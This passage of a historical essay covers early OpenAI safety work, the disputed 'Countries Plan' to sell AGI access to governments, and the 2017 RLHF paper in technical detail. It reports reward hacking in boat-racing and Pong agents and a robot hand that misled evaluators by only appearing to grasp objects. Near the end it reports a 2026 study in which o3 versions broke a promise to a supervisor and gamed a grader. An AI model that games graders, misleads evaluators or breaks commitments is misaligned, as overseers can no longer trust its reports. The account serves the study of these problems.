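Amodei responded by co-founding Anthropic, which also trains frontier models. He evidently still believed that safety researchers should work at the frontier, but no longer believed that they could rely on influence in a company someone else controlled.

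In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation and its safety and security committee. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), that board governs safety practices at the for-profit company. This is a formal version of the influence that Open Philanthropy sought through Karnofsky's seat. One commenter on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* wrote that affiliation with OpenAI had historically led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, to behave in "low-integrity ways". This resembles Hoffman's fear that OpenAI would influence the people who had come to influence it.

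### The Countries Plan

Before the end of 2017, the need for money brought Amodei into conflict with OpenAI's leaders over safety, as Musk was pulling back and computing costs were rising. Hagey and Jin reported that in the autumn Amodei hired an ethics and policy adviser, who gave a presentation to OpenAI's leaders. The adviser proposed that the nonprofit coordinate between AI companies, and eventually between those companies and the US government, as a step towards an international regime for advanced AI.

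Brockman thought OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China), so as not to upset the balance between them. Amodei thought that selling AGI to Russia and China amounted to treason, and considered resigning.

Roose reported a similar story about a "Countries Plan", citing five people who knew about it. In 龙's summary, Brockman and Sutskever came up with an auction in which governments would bid for rights to OpenAI's future AGI. They reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI from any private company because it would matter so much to national security, so OpenAI might as well sell the rights now and use the money to build it. 量子位 adds that the leaders had first imagined a consortium of countries that would develop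 AGI together, share the benefits and manage the risks, and that the plan only later became a competition between countries for priority access.

In December 2017 Amodei wrote to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives to object to the plan to sell governments priority access. He argued that it would intensify an arms race when OpenAI ought to be reducing one, that it might lead to human rights atrocities, and that it would undermine OpenAI's moral legitimacy. He insisted that OpenAI should aim to benefit humanity as a whole, in line with its stated mission, whereas a government that had paid for priority access would expect to benefit first.

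According to the two Chinese accounts, OpenAI shelved the plan once Microsoft became involved. But Microsoft did not invest until 2019, and Hagey and Jin wrote that people at OpenAI discussed the idea only briefly, so the company may have dropped the plan sooner.

An OpenAI spokesperson disputed the most damaging part of the story, telling The Atlantic that OpenAI had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration but never selling AGI to any country. Some of this disagreement may be over what counts as a sale, since a government that pays to join a collaboration and gets early access to AGI in return has arguably bought something. But Amodei's email shows that at least one senior researcher understood the plan as a sale at the time, and the five people who spoke to Roose remembered governments competing to pay.

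## The first major paper, on learning from human preferences

On 12 June 2017, Amodei, Christiano and four other researchers released *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017), which described a way to train an AI system without writing a reward function. A person watches pairs of short video clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair, and a neural network learns from those choices what to reward. The researchers used this method to teach simulated robots to walk and do backflips, and to teach agents to play Atari games. The method later became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

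### How the two laboratories came to work together

Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown worked on the paper at OpenAI, with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, working on it at DeepMind. Brown had moved to Google Brain by the time of the NIPS conference in December, so the conference version lists him there, with a note that he did the work at OpenAI.

Christiano had been writing about the idea since 2015. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalled that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in the harder problems he expected to come up later. He wanted to overcome this practical objection. He considered using synthetic feedback, where a program stands in for the person, but Amodei convinced him that real human feedback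 would be more compelling.

In this account, Christiano calls Amodei, the other member of the two-person safety team, "my manager." He also writes that Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017, so Irving was very likely the third member Amodei was expecting.

It is less clear who suggested working with DeepMind. Amodei told Wiblin that the collaboration was partly meant to get the two organisations working together, and that it helped that he had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while. He thought conflict was less likely between laboratories whose researchers were friends, but he did not know whether this would still work with many more organisations. DeepMind's Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) gave a different reason in *Learning through human feedback*, writing that safety research had to be open and collaborative if the best practices were to spread widely.

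In the interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), Leike said that he hoped for more joint projects and that follow-up work had already begun. The joint paper is only modest evidence that the two laboratories could avoid a race, since neither gave up much by sharing a method for training simulated robots.

### The training loop

The method has five steps:

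1. The agent acts in its environment, at first more or less at random.
2. A person sees two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the left one, the right one, "tie" or "can't tell".
3. A neural network called the reward model learns to give higher rewards to the kind of behaviour the person chose.
4. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to collect as much of this predicted reward as it can.
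5. The program selects new pairs of clips for the person to compare.

In practice all of this happens at once, so the reward model keeps changing while the agent trains against it.

Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects rewards to choices. The model assigns a reward to each moment of a clip, and adding these up gives the clip's total, R. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person prefers clip 1 with probability

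P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose the reward model gives clip 1 a total of 3 and clip 2 a total of 2. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) is about 7.4, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4), or about 0.73. Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings determining the predicted chance that one beats the other.

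Training then adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the person's choices are ones the model considered unlikely. For one comparison it is

loss = −μ₁ ln P − μ₂ ln(1 − P)

If the person picks clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they pick clip 2, the values are reversed. For a tie, both are 0.5. The program discards pairs marked "can't tell". In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1, as the model predicted, and 1.31 if they pick clip 2. In the second case, training narrows the gap between the two totals or reverses it.

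This formula puts P very close to 0 or 1 when the totals are far apart, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps P between 0.05 and 0.95. If the totals differ by 10 and the person picks the lower one, the loss is about 3 instead of about 10, so a single mistake does much less damage to the reward model.

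The researchers used three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons, to decide which pairs of clips to show. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the models disagreed most. This was meant to save the person from making comparisons whose results the models could already predict, but the method was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

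### Simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues chose tasks that already had a reward function, hid it from the agent, and used it to measure how well the agent had learned. They compared human feedback with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, and with synthetic feedback from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

The researchers removed other clues to the goal of each task. They blacked out the on-screen score in the Atari games. They also stopped ending episodes when a robot fell over or a player died, because the agent could have learned from the early endings what to avoid.

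Most of the feedback came from contractors, who had a short description of each task and typically took three to five seconds per comparison. Each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

The experiments included eight robot tasks, such as making a simulated one-legged robot hop to the right or balancing a pendulum. With 700 comparisons, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, but their training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, they did slightly better than those agents, perhaps because the reward model had learned to assign reward to behaviour that usually comes just before success.

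Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On the Ant task they were clearly better, partly because the researchers had told the contractors to prefer clips where the robot was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal.

The robot results are less reliable than they look, because Christiano and colleagues ran each task only once with human feedback, compared with five runs for each of the other methods. One of the authors gave the feedback on two of the eight tasks because the team was short of time.

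The seven Atari games were harder, and contractors made 5,500 comparisons for each. The two clips in a comparison together covered 50 steps of play, so people saw at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a training run, or about 0.6%.

| Game | Result compared with training on the true score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Synthetic feedback matched it or came close, even with 3,300 comparisons |
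| Seaquest | Synthetic feedback came close eventually, but learned more slowly |
| Qbert | Synthetic feedback came close eventually; with human feedback the agent never beat the first level |
| SpaceInvaders, Breakout | Synthetic feedback never caught up, though the agent improved a lot |
| Enduro | Human feedback did better than the true score |

On most games, human feedback did about as well as the same number of synthetic comparisons or slightly worse, and often no better than 40% fewer synthetic comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suggested that contractors had made mistakes, judged inconsistently, or worked at an uneven pace, so that too many comparisons came from the same stage of training. They thought short clips of Qbert might be confusing. Leike and colleagues wrote more bluntly that the method "failed to work at all" in Qbert and Breakout.

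In the driving game Enduro, the player has to overtake other cars. An agent driving at random rarely overtakes any, so it learns little from the true score. People in effect shaped the reward by also giving the agent credit for getting closer to the car in front.

### The backflip

The method was meant for tasks with no reward function. In the best-known example, Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach the simulated hopping robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. Meanwhile, the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip by hand. It worked, but they thought the resulting backflip was much less elegant.

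They taught two other behaviours in the same way. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned to stay level with other cars after about 1,300, though changes in the background confused it.

The authors gave the feedback for all three behaviours themselves. Because there was no true reward to measure against, they could judge the results only by watching them. The results are good evidence that a person can teach something they would struggle to define. They are weaker evidence that a person without technical training could do the same, and the contractors' work is more relevant to that question.

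Other researchers had learned reward functions from human preferences since at least 2011, but on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues presented their contribution as making this approach work with modern deep learning at a reasonable price. They estimated that training an Atari agent cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 human comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already similar, they saw diminishing returns in reducing the cost of human labor further.

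Several thousand comparisons are reasonable for Atari, but DeepMind's authors thought they would be too many for real-world problems. Amodei suggested giving people richer ways to respond, such as using language or pointing to the part of the screen that showed good behaviour. He also cautioned that the results so far were limited to very simple environments, according to The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017).

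In the reviews NIPS published of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the first reviewer noted that the paper had little theory and no guarantees, but recommended accepting it because the problem was important and the experiments were well done.

### What the method left unsolved

Amodei told Wiblin that the paper was about reward hacking and scalable supervision, and that it did not solve all, or even most, of AI safety. It helps with reward hacking as Amodei and Clark had hoped after the boat race, because people would choose a clip of the boat racing over one of it going in circles. It helps with supervision because the reward model can score millions of steps that no person has time to watch.

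But the agent still maximises a reward function, and that function can be wrong. Christiano and colleagues tested what happened if people gave all their feedback at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely. Leike and colleagues called this reward hacking too.

Leike explained the cause to Wiblin and Harris as distributional shift. As the agent improves, it gets into situations the reward model has never seen. The reward model still makes confident predictions, as a speech recogniser might with an unfamiliar accent, and the agent pursues whatever the reward model overrates. Collecting feedback throughout training kept this under control, but that works only while people keep providing it. Leike, who called the work a "small step", did not yet know how much feedback was enough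 or how a system could detect when it needed more.

Even constant feedback does not help if the person giving it is mistaken. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the camera and the object, so it only looked to the evaluators as if it were grasping it. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

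The robot hand happened on a position that looked right on camera, people approved of it, and training reinforced it. The hand had no awareness of being watched, so a system can learn to mislead its evaluators without anything like the understanding of its programmers that the "treacherous turn" requires. The researchers could fix the hand because they could see what had gone wrong when they looked closely. It is harder to know what to do when evaluators cannot check the result at all, such as when a system proposes a design that nobody on the team understands.

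The paper left the other problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mostly unaddressed. Its agents explored by trying things at random, which was harmless only because they were in simulations. People might reject a clip in which a robot breaks a vase, but only if the vase is in view and breaks during the clip's two seconds.

Christiano had expected such difficulties. He thought judging the consequences of an AI's actions would be hard, and that a treacherous turn could cause trouble too quickly for anyone to correct it. He saw the 2017 method as a first step towards techniques in which AI systems help people with the judging. Starting there made sense because those techniques also depend on learning from expensive human feedback, and people had little reason to improve on a method they thought could not work.

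### From Atari to language models

Christiano wanted to try the method on language models next. In mid-2017 he built a prototype with Alec Radford, but the results did not look good enough to scale up. In 2018 Irving started a larger team, which finished its first project on language models in 2019. Christiano later took over the team, and some of its members began applying the method to OpenAI's products. When he left at the start of 2021, Leike, his co-author from DeepMind, took charge.

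RLHF is now a standard part of training language models, though developers also use other methods. When a question has a right answer, as in mathematics or programming, they can reward the model for finding it. Preferences are more useful when there is no right answer, such as when choosing the better of two poems, as the RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* explains.

This success revived the question of whether safety research speeds up AI. In reply to Christiano's post, one commenter argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment. Christiano answered that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well, and that someone would have developed RLHF sooner or later. His "wild guess" was that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful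 AI forward by perhaps a few days. He is probably right that someone would have developed RLHF anyway, but he was judging the effect of his own work, and nobody has a good way to check his estimate.

The weakness that the robot hand exposed still exists. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a reward model or an automatic test. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while the other's described a grader that rewarded honesty.

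In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could not finish its task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives figures of 40% and 24% for an earlier version. These were not the models OpenAI released, and the results do not show that RLHF in particular caused this behavior. But the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Some versions also reasoned explicitly about their graders. One answered 4 when a user asked for an odd number and a stray note indicated that the grader rewarded even ones.
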